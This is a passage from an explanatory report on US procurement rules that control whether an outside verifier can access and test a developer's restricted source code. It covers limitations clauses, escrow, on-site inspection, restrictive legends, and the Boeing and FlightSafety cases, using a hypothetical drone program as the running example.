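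A respondent wanted the department to delete verbs such as "modify" and "reproduce" from the rule on what a support contractor could do with the material, since the statute referred only to "access" and "use." The department kept the verbs because copyright law treats these activities separately. This helps a verifier, which may need to copy the navigation code into an analysis tool or insert lines that record intermediate values. After another comment, however, the department revised the definition of restricted rights so that a support contractor could do no more with software than the government could. The verifier can therefore use the software on only one computer at a time.

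The rule is less clear about whom a support contractor may share the code with. The interim rule allowed disclosure to an "authorized person." Two respondents feared this was too loose, and one suggestion was to keep the material inside the support contractor's organization. The department instead changed the phrase to "a person authorized to receive restricted rights computer software," which it considered more definite. The new wording still does not settle whether a verifier may send the navigation code to a specialist subcontractor, so the verifier would be wise to get the developer's written permission.

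The table compares the two documents as they apply to restricted software in 2026.

| Subject | Standard agreement | Limitations clause | Extra duties of a covered support contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Only for the named contract; no enhancing or reverse engineering | Only to perform the contract, including copying and modifying | Only for independent advice on the program; no use in competition |
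| Notice to the developer | Promptly after signing | None required of the contractor | Within 30 days of access or use |
| Employees | No express duty to bind them | Must have suitable obligations before access | No addition |
| Destruction | Within 30 days after the end date | No stated duty | No addition |
| Direct agreement with the developer | Optional | Not mentioned | Required if the developer asks |

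The limitations clause sets no destruction date, so the verifier has more freedom to keep its working files unless its contract requires it to return or destroy them. A developer that wants its code back would have to ask the program office or arrange it in a direct agreement with the verifier.

### Direct agreements between developer and verifier

Section 821 provided that the support contractor "will" enter into a nondisclosure agreement with the developer. The department made this optional for the developer, which can require a direct agreement from each support contractor or waive it in writing. The department reasoned in 2011 that the requirement was meant to protect the developer and should not become an unwanted burden. A company whose software passes through dozens of program offices may not want to negotiate with every firm that reads it.

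The developer can demand a nondisclosure agreement but cannot dictate its terms. The agreement must implement the restrictions in the limitations clause, and neither the developer nor the support contractor can make the other accept anything more. In the 2013 rulemaking, two respondents objected that support contractors would "balk" at the usual industry terms and that the restrictions in the clause "do not make a legally sufficient document." The department answered that the clause was already binding and that the parties could add terms by mutual consent.

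The department's rule is better for outside review than the one these respondents wanted. If developers could add terms at will, the Sandpiper developer might demand advance approval of the verifier's report, or a promise not to work on guidance software for five years. Such terms could compromise the verifier's independence or deter it from taking the job.

Two respondents also asked the department to withhold the material until a direct agreement was in place, because they feared that a support contractor that already had the files would have no incentive to sign. The department declined because the limitations clause bound the contractor before it received anything and gave the developer a right to sue. A program office can therefore send the navigation code to a qualified verifier while the two companies are still negotiating. Another respondent proposed letting developers use the government's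 standard nondisclosure agreement for this purpose. The department rejected this because the standard agreement lacks the special restrictions on support contractors and applies only when the recipient's contract does not contain the limitations clause.

The interim rule had required support contractors to give the contracting officer a copy of any direct agreement or waiver on request. The department had adapted this from the general procurement rules, which required contracting officers to obtain copies of such agreements. In 2013 it dropped the requirement, saying that the statute did not require it and that the administrative burden outweighed the benefit. Under the final rule, contracting officers did not have to obtain copies or check that the companies had signed the agreements properly.

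This saved some paperwork but made private terms harder for the government to see. A verifier could agree to show its draft findings to the Sandpiper developer first, or to leave certain details out of its report, and the program office might not know. The verifier would still owe the government independent and impartial advice under its contract, but a program office that wants to rule out such terms should require the verifier to hand over any direct agreement with the developer.

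### Reviewing machine code

If the Sandpiper contract called only for an executable copy of the navigation module, a verifier who signs the standard agreement may run the program on one computer, feed in simulated sensor readings and compare the calculated positions with the correct ones. This could reveal that the error grows during a long flight. To find the calculation responsible, an analyst would normally disassemble the program, translating its machine code into a readable list of processor instructions. The agreement forbids this, with no exception for safety or security testing. It also does not define reverse engineering, so the developer might object even to tests designed to work out the algorithm from its results.

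The limitations clause does not contain this ban, so whether a verifier working under it may decompile the module depends on what the words "for any other purpose" modify in the government's license. If they modify the whole restriction, the government may permit a verifier to decompile the module for management and oversight. If they modify only the separate bar on using software that the government has already decompiled, outside firms may not do any decompiling themselves. The comma before the phrase in the Department of War text slightly favors the first reading, but it would be risky for a verifier to rely on a comma.

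The same sentence of the license implies that the government may decompile restricted software as part of its right to modify it. The program office could therefore have its own engineers decompile the navigation module and then give the result to the verifier for oversight. Both readings seem to allow this, though it requires engineers with the right skills. Decompiled code also lacks the programmers' comments and most of the original names, so the verifier would work more slowly than with the source code.

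The developer can remove the doubt by giving written permission, which the program office should seek before it awards the development contract.

### The missing instruction for software

The choice between the two documents may depend on the 2026 instruction to insert the limitations clause, and that instruction does not mention software. The previous version of the clause, *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2023), cited three instructions, including one from the part of the regulation that then dealt with software. It also had a paragraph of definitions for contracts under which the government would provide software. The department removed that citation and the definitions when it merged the rules. The new clause cites a second instruction, 227.7104-4(b)(4), but that section has no paragraph (b)(4).

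The omission is probably an oversight, because the main part of the 2026 clause still covers "technical data or computer software." If a contracting officer nevertheless leaves the clause out, the consequences differ for each Sandpiper module. The telemetry module has no restrictions to enforce. For the steering module, a separate passage still requires the officer to add the clause before giving software under government purpose rights to a contractor that lacks it. No similar passage covers restricted software such as the navigation module. Without the clause, the verifier cannot be a covered Government support contractor, however independent it is. It would have to sign the standard agreement, which bans reverse engineering outright. The developer would lose the express ban on using its code to compete and the right to demand a direct agreement.

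Both companies therefore have a reason to ask for the clause, and the instruction does not forbid the contracting officer from adding it. The department could also correct the text fairly simply. In February 2012, it used a technical amendment to fix a numbering mistake in the 2011 interim rule that had made government purpose rights the minimum the government could accept in a negotiated license.

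### Suing over a leak

A developer can sue for any breach of the standard agreement. Under the limitations clause, it can sue directly for unauthorized duplication, release or disclosure, but unauthorized use is not listed. Suppose an engineer at the verifier remembered the navigation method and used it to prepare a bid for another aircraft, without copying the code or showing it to anyone. This would breach the agreement. An ordinary contractor bound by the clause would also have broken its promise to the government, but the developer might have to rely on trade secret law to recover its loss.

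The developer has a stronger position against a covered support contractor. The contractor acknowledges that if it breaches its extra duties, including the ban on competing, the developer may sue it for damages and other remedies, and the government may bring criminal, civil or administrative proceedings. This acknowledgment does not create a crime, so a prosecutor would still need a statute such as the one on theft of trade secrets.

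A developer may be unable to sue the government when a recipient misuses its marked material. Under the small business version of the data-rights clause, the developer releases the government from liability for authorized disclosures and must seek relief from the recipient alone. A judgment against a small verifier with few assets might be worth very little.

A breach is also likely to be difficult to prove. The developer learns from the notices which firm has its code, but neither document lets the developer inspect the firm's computers or requires the firm to log who opened the files. Government staff, the developer's own employees and other contractors may all have had copies.

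When respondents questioned in 2013 whether the limitations clause was legally binding, the department insisted that it was but did not cite a court decision in which a developer had recovered from a support contractor. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached a cooperative research agreement by disclosing a company's protected information. The case offers only limited guidance because the company sued the government under an agreement between the two of them. A developer suing a verifier would be enforcing a contract between two other parties, and would have to show that the leak came from the verifier.

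## Inspection, escrow and other access without delivery of the code

A cautious developer may prefer to keep its source code on its own premises so that a verifier has no copy to leak. If the contract allows this, the verifier must read the code there or over a network connection, or rely on a copy that a neutral company holds in escrow. These arrangements protect the developer well but limit the tests a verifier can run and the evidence it can keep.

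### Withholding and ordering under the civilian clause

Civilian agencies generally set data rights through FAR clause 52.227-14. The codified version, *Rights in Data-General* (2014), was still in the March 2026 edition of the regulation. This version lets a developer withhold privately developed software that qualifies as restricted. The developer must identify what it is withholding and supply form, fit and function data instead. For software, these data describe what the program does and how well it must perform, but exclude the source code, algorithms and flow charts.

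Suppose a civilian agency buys Sandpiper aircraft to map wildfires. The developer withholds the navigation source code but supplies a specification with a position accuracy of five meters. A verifier could fly the aircraft and check that figure. But if the aircraft failed the test on long flights, the verifier could not trace the error to a line of code.

To get the code, the agency needs Alternate III, an optional addition to the clause. FAR's *Part 27* (2026), the replacement text that agencies now use, keeps this option. The agency can list the software in the contract or demand it in writing while the work is under way. If the contract lacks Alternate III, the contracting officer can add it by modification, but would normally need the developer's agreement and might have to pay for it.

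The restricted rights notice in Alternate III allows the government to disclose the software to support service contractors and their subcontractors, and to copy it for their use. Unlike the defense route for support contractors, the notice does not require these firms to be unaffiliated with the developer's competitors. A civilian agency could therefore choose from a wider range of reviewers, though the developer would have more reason to worry about them.

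The notice is stricter about computers. It allows use on the computers for which the government acquired the software, on their replacements, and on a backup if one of those computers fails. The same limits apply to support contractors. The wildfire agency acquired the navigation module for its aircraft, so a verifier's laboratory computers may not be covered. Contracting officers can specify different rights, and the FAR text advises them to consider networks and remote terminals. A program office that expects an outside review should have the contract cover the verifier's computers.

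If Sandpiper's terrain map was developed privately and is delivered as a database, the civilian rules treat it as limited rights data instead of restricted software. The agency then needs Alternate II to order the map, and may disclose it outside the government only for purposes listed in a different notice from the one for software. Agencies may add evaluation by nongovernment evaluators or use by support service contractors to that list. If the agency overlooked these requirements, the verifier might receive the navigation code without the map it reads.

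### Inspection at the developer's site

Alternate V gives the government a right to inspect data at the developer's facility, including software the developer has withheld. The contracting officer may send a designee from outside the government, so a verifier could do the inspection. The right lasts for up to three years after the government accepts all the items due under the contract. If the agency accepted the last Sandpiper aircraft in June 2027, it could inspect the code under Alternate V until June 2030, but not after an accident in 2031.

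An inspector may examine the material only to check whether the developer was right to claim that it is restricted, or to evaluate "work performance under the contract." A search for rounding errors probably falls under the second purpose if the contract requires accurate navigation. The developer could reply that it wrote the module years earlier, so reading it does not evaluate work done under this contract. An agency can avoid that argument by naming safety and accuracy reviews as permitted purposes.

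The developer may also exempt particular items from inspection if the agency agrees to list them in the contract. A program office should read that list before signing, because the developer is likely to exempt the files it considers most valuable, which could well include the navigation module.

If the developer shows that using a particular inspector would "possibly" result in a conflict of interest, which is a low threshold, the government must designate someone else. The objection does not cancel the inspection, but if only two or three firms understand small guidance systems, replacing the inspector could delay the agency by months or leave it with a reviewer who knows less about the subject.

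Alternate V does not mention copying files, running the program or connecting analysis tools. A developer could let the verifier scroll through the navigation code on a locked computer and argue that this met its obligation. A verifier limited to scrolling would have trouble finding a small error that builds up over thousands of calculations.

The overhaul has changed little about inspection. The older text, FAR's *Inspection of data at the contractor's facility*, has the same purposes, provision for nongovernmental inspectors and three-year period. Agencies adopt the new text through their own deviations. OPM, the government's personnel agency, told its buyers to follow the new text instead of the codified regulation, and listed the standard license for commercial software among the clauses removed. The government's September 2026 proposal to base civilian data rights on the defense model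 could bring larger changes.

Defense buyers cannot simply add Alternate V, because the Department of War instructs them to use its own rules instead of this part of the FAR. The military Sandpiper program would therefore have to negotiate its own inspection right.

The development contract would also have to specify how the visiting verifier is bound. The limitations clause covers marked information that the government furnishes. If the developer shows its code directly to the verifier, the government has arguably furnished nothing, and the developer may insist on a nondisclosure agreement before granting access. The rule that stops developers from dictating terms to covered support contractors might not prevent this. The contract should therefore attach the verifier's nondisclosure agreement, so that the developer cannot add a ban on reporting faults on the day of the inspection.

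### Electronic access and advance consent at NASA

NASA runs its own independent verification and validation program. Under its software engineering requirements (NPR 7150.2), project managers must require developers to give NASA electronic access to the source code developed for the project, in a form that NASA can modify. An analyst can then run the code through a checking tool, which would be difficult with a printout or a view-only screen. Because the requirement refers to code "developed for the project," NASA may not get access to a module written years before the contract, like Sandpiper's navigation software, unless the project asks for it separately.

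Since 2005, NASA's supplement to the FAR has dealt with confidentiality through two clauses. Under the release clause (1852.237-73), a developer agrees in advance that NASA may share the developer's sensitive information with the agency's service contractors. Under the access clause (1852.237-72), which goes into the service contractor's contract, the contractor may use the information only for the services it provides and must limit access to employees who need it. The contractor must also train those employees, obtain a written commitment from each and monitor compliance.

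NASA therefore does not have to seek a developer's permission each time it brings in a reviewer. The access clause is also more specific about employees than the defense limitations clause, which requires suitable obligations but no training. Neither NASA clause requires a developer to deliver source code, so a project still has to obtain the code through other contract terms.

### Alternatives to source code in the 2023 defense rule

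The Defense Department considered alternatives to delivery when it implemented a 2017 law on buying noncommercial software. The law requires negotiators to consider all the software and related materials the government will need over the life of a program. The department published a proposal in January 2022, held a public meeting that March and received comments from eight respondents. The department's final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), took effect on March 22, 2023.

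One respondent listed alternatives to the formal delivery of source code and design details among the points on which industry and the department agreed. Another wanted the department to require contracting officers to consider such alternatives. The department kept the word "should," which in federal procurement means that officers follow the instruction unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. It reasoned that officers needed to consider what was practicable in each purchase.

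In response to comments about modern software companies, the department added access agreements for cloud-based and subscription software to its examples. Under these agreements, the software stays on the supplier's computers and the customer uses it over a network. Some respondents also asked the department to exempt service contracts, including software sold as a service. It declined because its policy requires buyers to plan for intellectual property whether a supplier provides a product or a service.

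Several respondents objected to a change that replaced the government's "minimum needs" with its "life-cycle needs." They feared program offices would ask for too much and overpay. The department answered that contracting officers had misunderstood the word "minimum," and that the new phrase matched the law. The change helps verifiers because the department counts testing, along with operation and support, among the life-cycle activities buyers must plan for. A program office can cite this when requesting the files a verifier needs.

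The rule also extended this planning to commercial software, despite the objection that Congress had meant only noncommercial software. The department acknowledged that the law expressly referred to noncommercial software, but concluded that it did not prevent the wider use. Officers may consider the same factors for a commercial product unless those factors are inappropriate, but the supplier may still refuse.

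### Escrow

Escrow is a commercial arrangement that mainly protects customers against a supplier going out of business. The developer deposits its source code with a neutral company, the escrow agent. The customer has no access to the code unless a listed event occurs, typically the developer's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the software. The agent then releases the code to the customer.

A standard escrow agreement would be of little use to the Sandpiper program office, which wants a review while the developer is solvent and cooperative. The parties could add other release events, such as a crash, a fault that the developer cannot explain within 60 days, or a request from an independent verifier. A developer would probably resist the last one, because it would let the government obtain the code almost at will.

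The deposit may also be useless by the time it is released. If the developer deposited the navigation code in 2026 and changed it twice afterward, the agent would hold an old version. The deposit might also lack a library the module depends on or the compiler that turns the source code into machine code. A good agreement requires a fresh deposit with each new version and lets someone build the program from the deposit to test it. It should also state that the government may give the released code to a verifier, because release from escrow does not by itself widen the government's license.

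### Ordering the files later

Deferred ordering gives a defense program office three years after final acceptance to request files it left out of the contract. This can be fairly cheap. Under the older form of the clause, 7027, the government pays only for converting the material to the required form, copying it and delivering it.

The clause in that form leaves out the older navigation module and sets a separate deadline for subcontractors. A subcontractor's duty to supply technical data about an item ends three years after the main developer accepts the subcontractor's last delivery of that item. Suppose the main developer accepted a sensor supplier's last delivery in January 2025 and the government accepted the last aircraft in June 2027. The program office could order the telemetry code until June 2030, but its right to the supplier's sensor data would expire in January 2028.

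The civilian equivalent, clause 52.227-16, has the same basic three-year period. It covers data first produced under the contract as well as data "specifically used" in it, which could include the older navigation module. But it does not override the developer's right to withhold restricted software, so the agency would still need Alternate III.

### What audits found when programs did not buy early

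Two audits published in 2025 examined military programs that had not secured the files or rights they later needed. The audits mostly concern maintenance and competition between suppliers, and neither tested whether an outside verifier could obtain source code. But a verifier depends on the same purchasing decisions, so the findings give some indication of how often a review might lack the files or rights it needs.

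The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) covered 4 of 63 programs between July 2024 and June 2025. The auditors read strategies, solicitations and contracts, visited the program offices and interviewed staff. They did not choose the four programs at random, so their findings cannot be used to estimate results for the other 59.

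Of the four offices, only the one buying a $13.1 billion airborne command post could adequately show how it had decided what data it needed. The other three had plans, but could not show that they had consulted their engineers and other specialists or held the required review of data requirements. Staff had left, and the rules did not expressly require offices to keep the records. A verifier joining such a program might find nobody who could explain why the contract omitted the source code.

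The Air Force had contracts worth $658.1 million for the tail kit of the B61-12 nuclear bomb. It had planned to buy a package of technical data for refurbishing the kit, with government purpose rights, so that companies could compete for the work. The contract for the first development phase included those rights. The contracts for the second phase and for production kept the option to buy the package but left out the rights. Staff told the auditors that this may have been an oversight, and that budget cuts had prevented the office from using the option.

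As a result, the Air Force depended on the original manufacturer. Staff later tried to challenge the restrictions on data they had received, but too much time had passed since delivery. Program staff said the restrictions had increased technical risk. DoD OIG recommended that offices keep records of their data decisions and that key staff take an estimated 21 hours of courses. The Defense Department accepted the first recommendation, but the Air Force did not fully commit to the second.

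The tail kit shows the weakness of a priced option, which the department had recommended to program managers in 2014 for cases where needs were uncertain. An option costs little at the start, but a later manager has to find the money to exercise it.

*Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, covers five systems already in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 aircraft, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. It draws on program documents and interviews from an audit that ran from March 2024 to September 2025. The auditors chose programs with known data problems, so the problems in this sample are probably worse than those across the department as a whole.

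All five programs relied on a single supplier for some maintenance because they lacked data or rights. After failing to buy unlimited rights for the basic Stryker vehicle, the Army signed a five-year support contract worth about $534 million with the original manufacturer, without competition. On one Littoral Combat Ship, a repair firm would not replace a crane motor unless the original manufacturer was present. The crew waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

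GAO also describes a broader Defense Department survey of more than 200 programs in service. Half had gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house maintenance, and most had been unable to remove the barriers. Nearly half said the price quoted for data, software or rights was not fair and reasonable. The survey is better evidence than the five case studies of how common the problem is, although it relies on self-reporting by program offices.

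Two of the case studies are more relevant to access without delivery. F-35 officials receive copies of data from the contractor's systems at fixed times, but one official said these copies are often out of date. To see current data, the program pays for access to the contractor's systems. On the F/A-18, the Navy negotiated a special license with three levels of access when it bought the last aircraft. The most restrictive level covers 20 system specifications, which a small number of program officials may view on request when needed. The manufacturer has been removing sensitive details from these specifications so that the program can use them more freely.

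Sandpiper's developer might accept the F/A-18 arrangement as a compromise for its navigation code. The license would need to name any outside verifier, because permission for "program officials" would probably exclude a contractor. The program office should also be wary of edited documents, because the developer might remove the navigation algorithm as a sensitive detail, and the verifier has to check that algorithm.

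Officials told GAO that late remedies, including deferred ordering and reverse engineering, generally work less well than contracting for data early. GAO recommended better guidance for programs already in service, and the department agreed. The audits describe programs that suffered from missing data. GAO did not set out to count programs that bought data they never used, so the audits do not establish that buying early is always worth the cost.

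### Inspection compared with delivery

The table compares what a verifier could normally do under each arrangement. Special contract terms can improve any of them.

| Arrangement | Reproduce the developer's results | Run new tests | Keep as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of source code | Yes, if the delivery includes the build tools and data | Yes, on its own computers, within the license | The code itself, until any destruction date |
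| Inspection on site | Only with the developer's equipment and help | Only if the contract allows it | Notes, if the developer permits them |
| Network or cloud access | With the tools that the service allows | Within the service's limits | Results that the verifier may export |
| Escrow | After release | After release | A dated copy held by the agent |

For Sandpiper, delivery is clearly better. The verifier could rebuild the navigation module, add code to record the error after each calculation, and run long simulated flights until it found the cause. Another firm could repeat the work to check the conclusion. The license would still have to permit use on enough computers, and the program office would have to request newer versions as the code changed.

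Inspection may be enough if the verifier has only a narrow question, such as whether the module stores positions with enough decimal places. An experienced engineer might answer it in an afternoon. The developer keeps its files, and the government avoids storing another company's secrets. AI developers have a similar reason to prefer reviews on their own premises, since anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model elsewhere.

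A less obvious weakness of on-site review is that it can be hard to prove later what the verifier saw. The developer might show one version of the code and install another, perhaps by mistake. To guard against this, the verifier could calculate a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It could also watch the developer build the program from the source code and compare the result with the software on the aircraft. This comparison works only if the developer's tools produce identical output each time.

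If the Sandpiper developer refuses delivery, the program office should ask for both inspection and escrow. The verifier would work at the developer's site, with the right to run its own tools and take away its notes and test results. The developer would deposit the exact version reviewed with an escrow agent, and the verifier would keep a hash of that version. If an aircraft later strayed off course, the agent would release the copy so that investigators could check whether the verifier had missed something. The developer would otherwise keep control of its code.

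## Restrictive legends and the disputes over them, 2020 to 2025

Once a developer delivers its code, copies can reach people who have never seen the development contract. An engineer at the verifier may receive Sandpiper's steering module from a program manager who joined long after the parties signed the contract. The restrictive legend, a prescribed notice on the delivered material, lets that engineer see whose code it is and which license applies.

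The legend also has legal effect, because under Department of War rules a developer can assert restrictions on the government's rights in noncommercial data or software only by marking what it delivers. The verifier's duties depend on the marking too, since the standard nondisclosure agreement applies its main limits to material "marked with" a particular legend. If the developer forgot to mark the navigation module, a verifier that had signed the agreement could argue that those limits did not apply.

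### The authorized legends

The 2026 clause for noncommercial material authorizes four legends, along with an ordinary copyright notice.

| Legend | Details it must show | What a verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Government purpose rights | Contract number, developer's name and address, expiration date | Check whether the restrictions have expired |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Contract number, developer's name and address | Notify the developer promptly of its access |
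| Restricted rights (software) | Contract number, developer's name and address | Notify the developer promptly of its access |
| Special license rights | Contract number and license number | Ask for a copy of the license, because the legend omits its terms |

Companies in the small business research program have another legend, which shows when their protection period ends. The Intellectual Property Strategist points out that no legend exists for unlimited rights. Sandpiper's telemetry module would normally arrive unmarked, so a verifier could not tell it apart from a module the developer had forgotten to mark.

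The request for notice appears in the legend and applies to anyone outside the government who gets access. The limitations clause does not require an ordinary contractor to notify the developer, so an engineer may learn of the request only by reading the legend. A verifier should probably comply anyway, since a short letter takes little effort and avoids an argument later.

The developer must place the legend conspicuously on the transmittal document or storage container, and on each printed page that contains restricted material. If only part of a page is restricted, the developer must identify that part, for example by circling or underlining it. Files sent from one computer to another must contain a notice. These rules do not expressly require a legend inside every source file. A programmer who copies one file out of the Sandpiper delivery could easily leave the legend behind, so a careful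 developer would repeat it at the top of each file. Model weights are harder to mark this way because people don't read them as text.

Developers of software for combat or combat simulation may not make it pause to display a license notice unless the contracting officer has given written permission before delivery. For example, a copyright screen should not delay the Sandpiper aircraft's software in calculating the aircraft's position.

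Anyone who copies marked material must copy the legend too, even if they copy only part of the material. If the verifier's report quotes ten lines of the navigation code, it should carry the restricted rights legend and identify those lines. The verifier could put the quotations in a separate appendix so that the program office can circulate the findings more freely.

The official restricted rights legend mistakenly cites clause 7014, which the 2026 text has emptied and marked "reserved." A developer that substitutes the correct number, 7989, departs from the prescribed wording and gives the government a technical reason to object. Until the department corrects the legend, the developer could use the official wording or get the contracting officer's written agreement to the change.

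### The list of restrictions in a bid

Before the government awards a contract, each bidder must list the data and software that it or its suppliers expect to deliver with restrictions. The form has columns for the item, the basis for the restriction, the license category and the name of the company asserting it. An official with authority to bind the bidder must sign it. A bidder with nothing to restrict enters "none."

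The Sandpiper developer would list the navigation module under restricted rights, citing private funding, and the steering module under government purpose rights, citing mixed funding. It would leave out the telemetry module. It would also leave out the operator's manual, because developers generally cannot restrict software documentation.

This list gives a program office planning an outside review its first good indication of how much a verifier will be able to examine. Contracting officers may consider the effect of the restrictions when they compare bids, but they may not exclude a product merely because its data or software has valid restrictions. They are supposed to resolve doubts about a claimed restriction before award. A bidder that omits the list gets a chance to supply it, but becomes ineligible if it still does not.

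The winner's list becomes an attachment to the contract, and the developer may not deliver an item with a restrictive legend unless the list includes it. The developer can add an item later because of new information or an inadvertent omission, but not if the omission would have materially affected the choice of winner. Suppose the Sandpiper developer had left the navigation module off its list, and a rival had lost narrowly after listing its own. The Sandpiper developer might then be unable to add or mark the module, even though it had paid for all of the work.

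Listing an item does not prove that the restriction is valid. The government can still ask for records and challenge the claim after award.

### Material delivered without a legend

The government presumes that it has unlimited rights in unmarked noncommercial data and software. A developer that left off a legend by mistake has six months from delivery to ask for permission to add one, unless the contracting officer extends the deadline.

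A request to add an omitted legend must identify the code and show that the omission was inadvertent and that the proposed legend is justified. The developer must also accept in writing that the government is not liable for anything it did with the code before the correction. As far as practicable, the government should avoid releasing the code while the request is pending.

The contracting officer should grant the request only if the code has stayed within the government or was released with restrictions on its use and disclosure. If the program office sent the unmarked navigation code in April to a verifier with no duty of confidentiality, the developer would probably be too late, even if it discovered the mistake in May. A confidentiality term in the review contract that covers all files, including unmarked ones, could protect the developer's secret and would place little burden on the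 verifier.

### Wrong form and wrong claim

A nonconforming marking has the wrong form, for example because the developer invented its own notice or changed the substance of an official one. Once the contracting officer notifies the developer, it has 60 days to fix the marking at its own expense. If it misses that deadline, the officer may strike or correct the marking and charge the developer for the work. For technical data, the officer may also withhold part of the payment in the meantime. The government may use the material before the marking is corrected, as long as it follows the license that the proper legend would have shown.

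An unjustified marking has the right form but restricts the government's rights more than the contractor is entitled to. An official restricted rights legend on the telemetry module would be unjustified, because the government paid for that module. The government and the contractor can agree at any time that a legend is unjustified and remove it. If they disagree, the government must formally challenge the legend, which can take far longer than 60 days.

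### Challenging the steering module's legend

Suppose the developer delivers the steering module in September 2026 with a restricted rights legend. Both sides paid for the module under a contract signed in March 2023, so the correct legend would show government purpose rights that expire in March 2028. The verifier wants to run the code on 40 computers at once, and the restricted rights license allows only one. A challenge would go roughly as follows:

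1. **Grounds.** The contracting officer needs reasonable grounds to doubt the legend. The verifier's need for more computers is not enough, but invoices charging steering work directly to the contract would be. The officer may first ask for an explanation and supporting records, which the contract requires the developer to keep.
2. **Notice.** The officer issues a written challenge, which the developer receives on January 11, 2027. The developer has 60 days, until March 12, to justify the legend, and it may ask for more time. If it does not respond, the officer must decide against it.
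3. **Decision.** If the developer responds on March 12, the officer has until May 11 to issue a final decision or give notice that it will take longer. The officer must issue a decision even if the developer turns out to be right.
4. **Appeal.** The developer may take the dispute to a board of contract appeals or a court. The government must continue to respect the legend until the appeal ends, unless the head of the agency notifies the developer that urgent or compelling circumstances require otherwise.

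The verifier might be the first to notice the problem. If the module's version history began after March 2023, the developer could hardly have finished the module privately before the contract. That would give the contracting officer a reason to ask for the accounting records, though it would not prove who paid.

The government generally has six years to challenge a legend, counted from final payment or delivery, whichever is later. If it made its final payment on the Sandpiper contract in December 2027, it could challenge the steering legend until December 2033. The government has no deadline if the material is publicly available without restrictions, if it has received the material without restrictions, or if the developer made the claim fraudulently. Officers are supposed to review the claims before they accept a delivery, when the people who know how the work was funded are easier to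 find.

The rule on appeals favors the developer. In the FlightSafety dispute discussed below, four years and eight months passed between the contracting officer's decision and the appeals court's ruling. A Sandpiper appeal of that length would end in January 2032, almost four years after the developer's commercial head start should have expired. The verifier could probably still receive the code for management and oversight, but would have to follow the narrower license until the appeal ended. The rule makes sense because a court cannot restore a secret that the government has already released, but it also means that a program office should not plan a review that depends on winning a challenge.

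### Boeing and notices to third parties

The authorized legends cover the government's rights, but Boeing's dispute with the Air Force was over a notice that the company had addressed to third parties.

Two contracts for work on an electronic warning system for the F-15 fighter required Boeing to deliver technical data with unlimited rights for the government, although Boeing still owned the data. Boeing put its own notice on each delivery. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Ruling Reinforces Technical Data Rights for Defense Contractors* (2021) reproduces the notice, which described the data as Boeing proprietary and required anyone outside the government to get written permission from Boeing or the government to use or disclose it.

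The Air Force rejected the deliveries because the notice was not on the list of authorized legends. Boeing offered a version that expressly acknowledged the government's unlimited rights, but the Air Force rejected that too. In July 2017 the Air Force ordered Boeing to correct the markings at its own expense. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defense contracts, agreed with the Air Force's reading of the clause.

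The parties disagreed on appeal about two consecutive sentences in the clause. The first provides that a developer may assert restrictions on the government's rights only by marking the data. The second provides that "only the following legends are authorized." The Air Force argued that the second sentence banned every other legend, whomever it addressed. In *The Boeing Company v. Secretary of the Air Force*, Lourie (2020), writing for the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, held that the second sentence applies only when a developer is trying to restrict the government, because the Air Force's reading would have left the first sentence with no purpose. The clause therefore does not forbid a notice that restricts only third parties.

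The government warned that developers would cover unrestricted data with unclear notices of their own, making the government's license harder to use. Its evidence of confusion was a declaration from one supervisor in Georgia. Boeing replied that it had used proprietary notices since at least 2002 without any contracting officer objecting, and that a ban would discourage innovative companies from working with the government. Lourie decided the case on the text but thought that his reading gave Boeing "a bare minimum of protection," because the company could at least tell the public that it owned the data.

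Boeing had the stronger case on the text and the evidence. But a lack of complaints from contracting officers does not show that the notices were harmless. A cautious engineer outside the government might see the word "proprietary" and set the file aside without telling anyone.

The court left open whether Boeing's notice in fact restricted the government, which would make it improper. The contracting officer had found that the notice would limit distribution and give Boeing authority over further use. An article on the legal site JD Supra sided with Boeing, arguing that the notice applied only to non-government entities. On this view, a notice that recognizes the government's authorization is consistent with unlimited rights, which include the right to authorize others.

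The court returned the question to the board, but Boeing and the Air Force agreed on a new marking before the board decided it, and the board dismissed the case on December 6, 2022, according to The Intellectual Property Strategist. The agreed text begins by identifying the material as noncommercial technical data that the government received with unlimited rights, so a reader outside the government can see that Boeing's ownership does not limit the government's license.

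The newsletter also mentions amendments to the marking rules proposed since the 2020 decision. None has led to an official legend for unlimited rights. The 2026 clause keeps both disputed sentences and applies them to software as well as technical data, so the court's reasoning probably allows third-party notices on source code too.

A verifier is a third party for these purposes, so if Sandpiper's telemetry code arrived with a notice like Boeing's original one, the verifier would need written permission, which the government could give. The simplest solution is a sentence in the review contract authorizing the verifier to use everything the program office supplies under unlimited rights. A notice that allowed only the developer to give permission would be harder to defend, because it would contradict the government's right to authorize others.

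### FlightSafety and commercial drawings

The clause on commercial technical data prescribes no legends, so developers write their own. FlightSafety International did so as a subcontractor supplying display equipment for C-5 transport aircraft simulators. The dispute concerned 21 drawings of commercial products that the company had developed entirely at its own expense.

Private funding normally lets a company restrict such drawings, unless they are data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training. The two sides agreed that three drawings fell within this exception, and they settled part of the case by treating the other 18 the same way.

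FlightSafety had used two markings on the drawings. The short one consisted of the company's name and the words "Proprietary" and "Rights Reserved." The long one also described the drawings as confidential, required the company's written authorization and included a copyright notice. When the Air Force objected, FlightSafety proposed a third marking, which acknowledged the government's unrestricted rights but made them subject to regulations that did not apply to the drawings.

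The contracting officer found the markings impermissible in June 2020. FlightSafety appealed to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which ruled against it on all three markings in an opinion by Administrative Judge Daniel Herzfeld. The Federal Circuit affirmed in February 2025 in *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Secretary of the Air Force*, with an opinion by Dyk (2025).

FlightSafety's broadest argument was that the government could challenge a marking on commercial data only by showing that public money had helped pay for the product. The statute presumes that companies develop commercial products privately, and allows a challenge to succeed "only if" the government proves otherwise. FlightSafety contended that Congress adopted the provision to encourage commercial contracting, partly by freeing companies from having to hand over technical data or rights in it.

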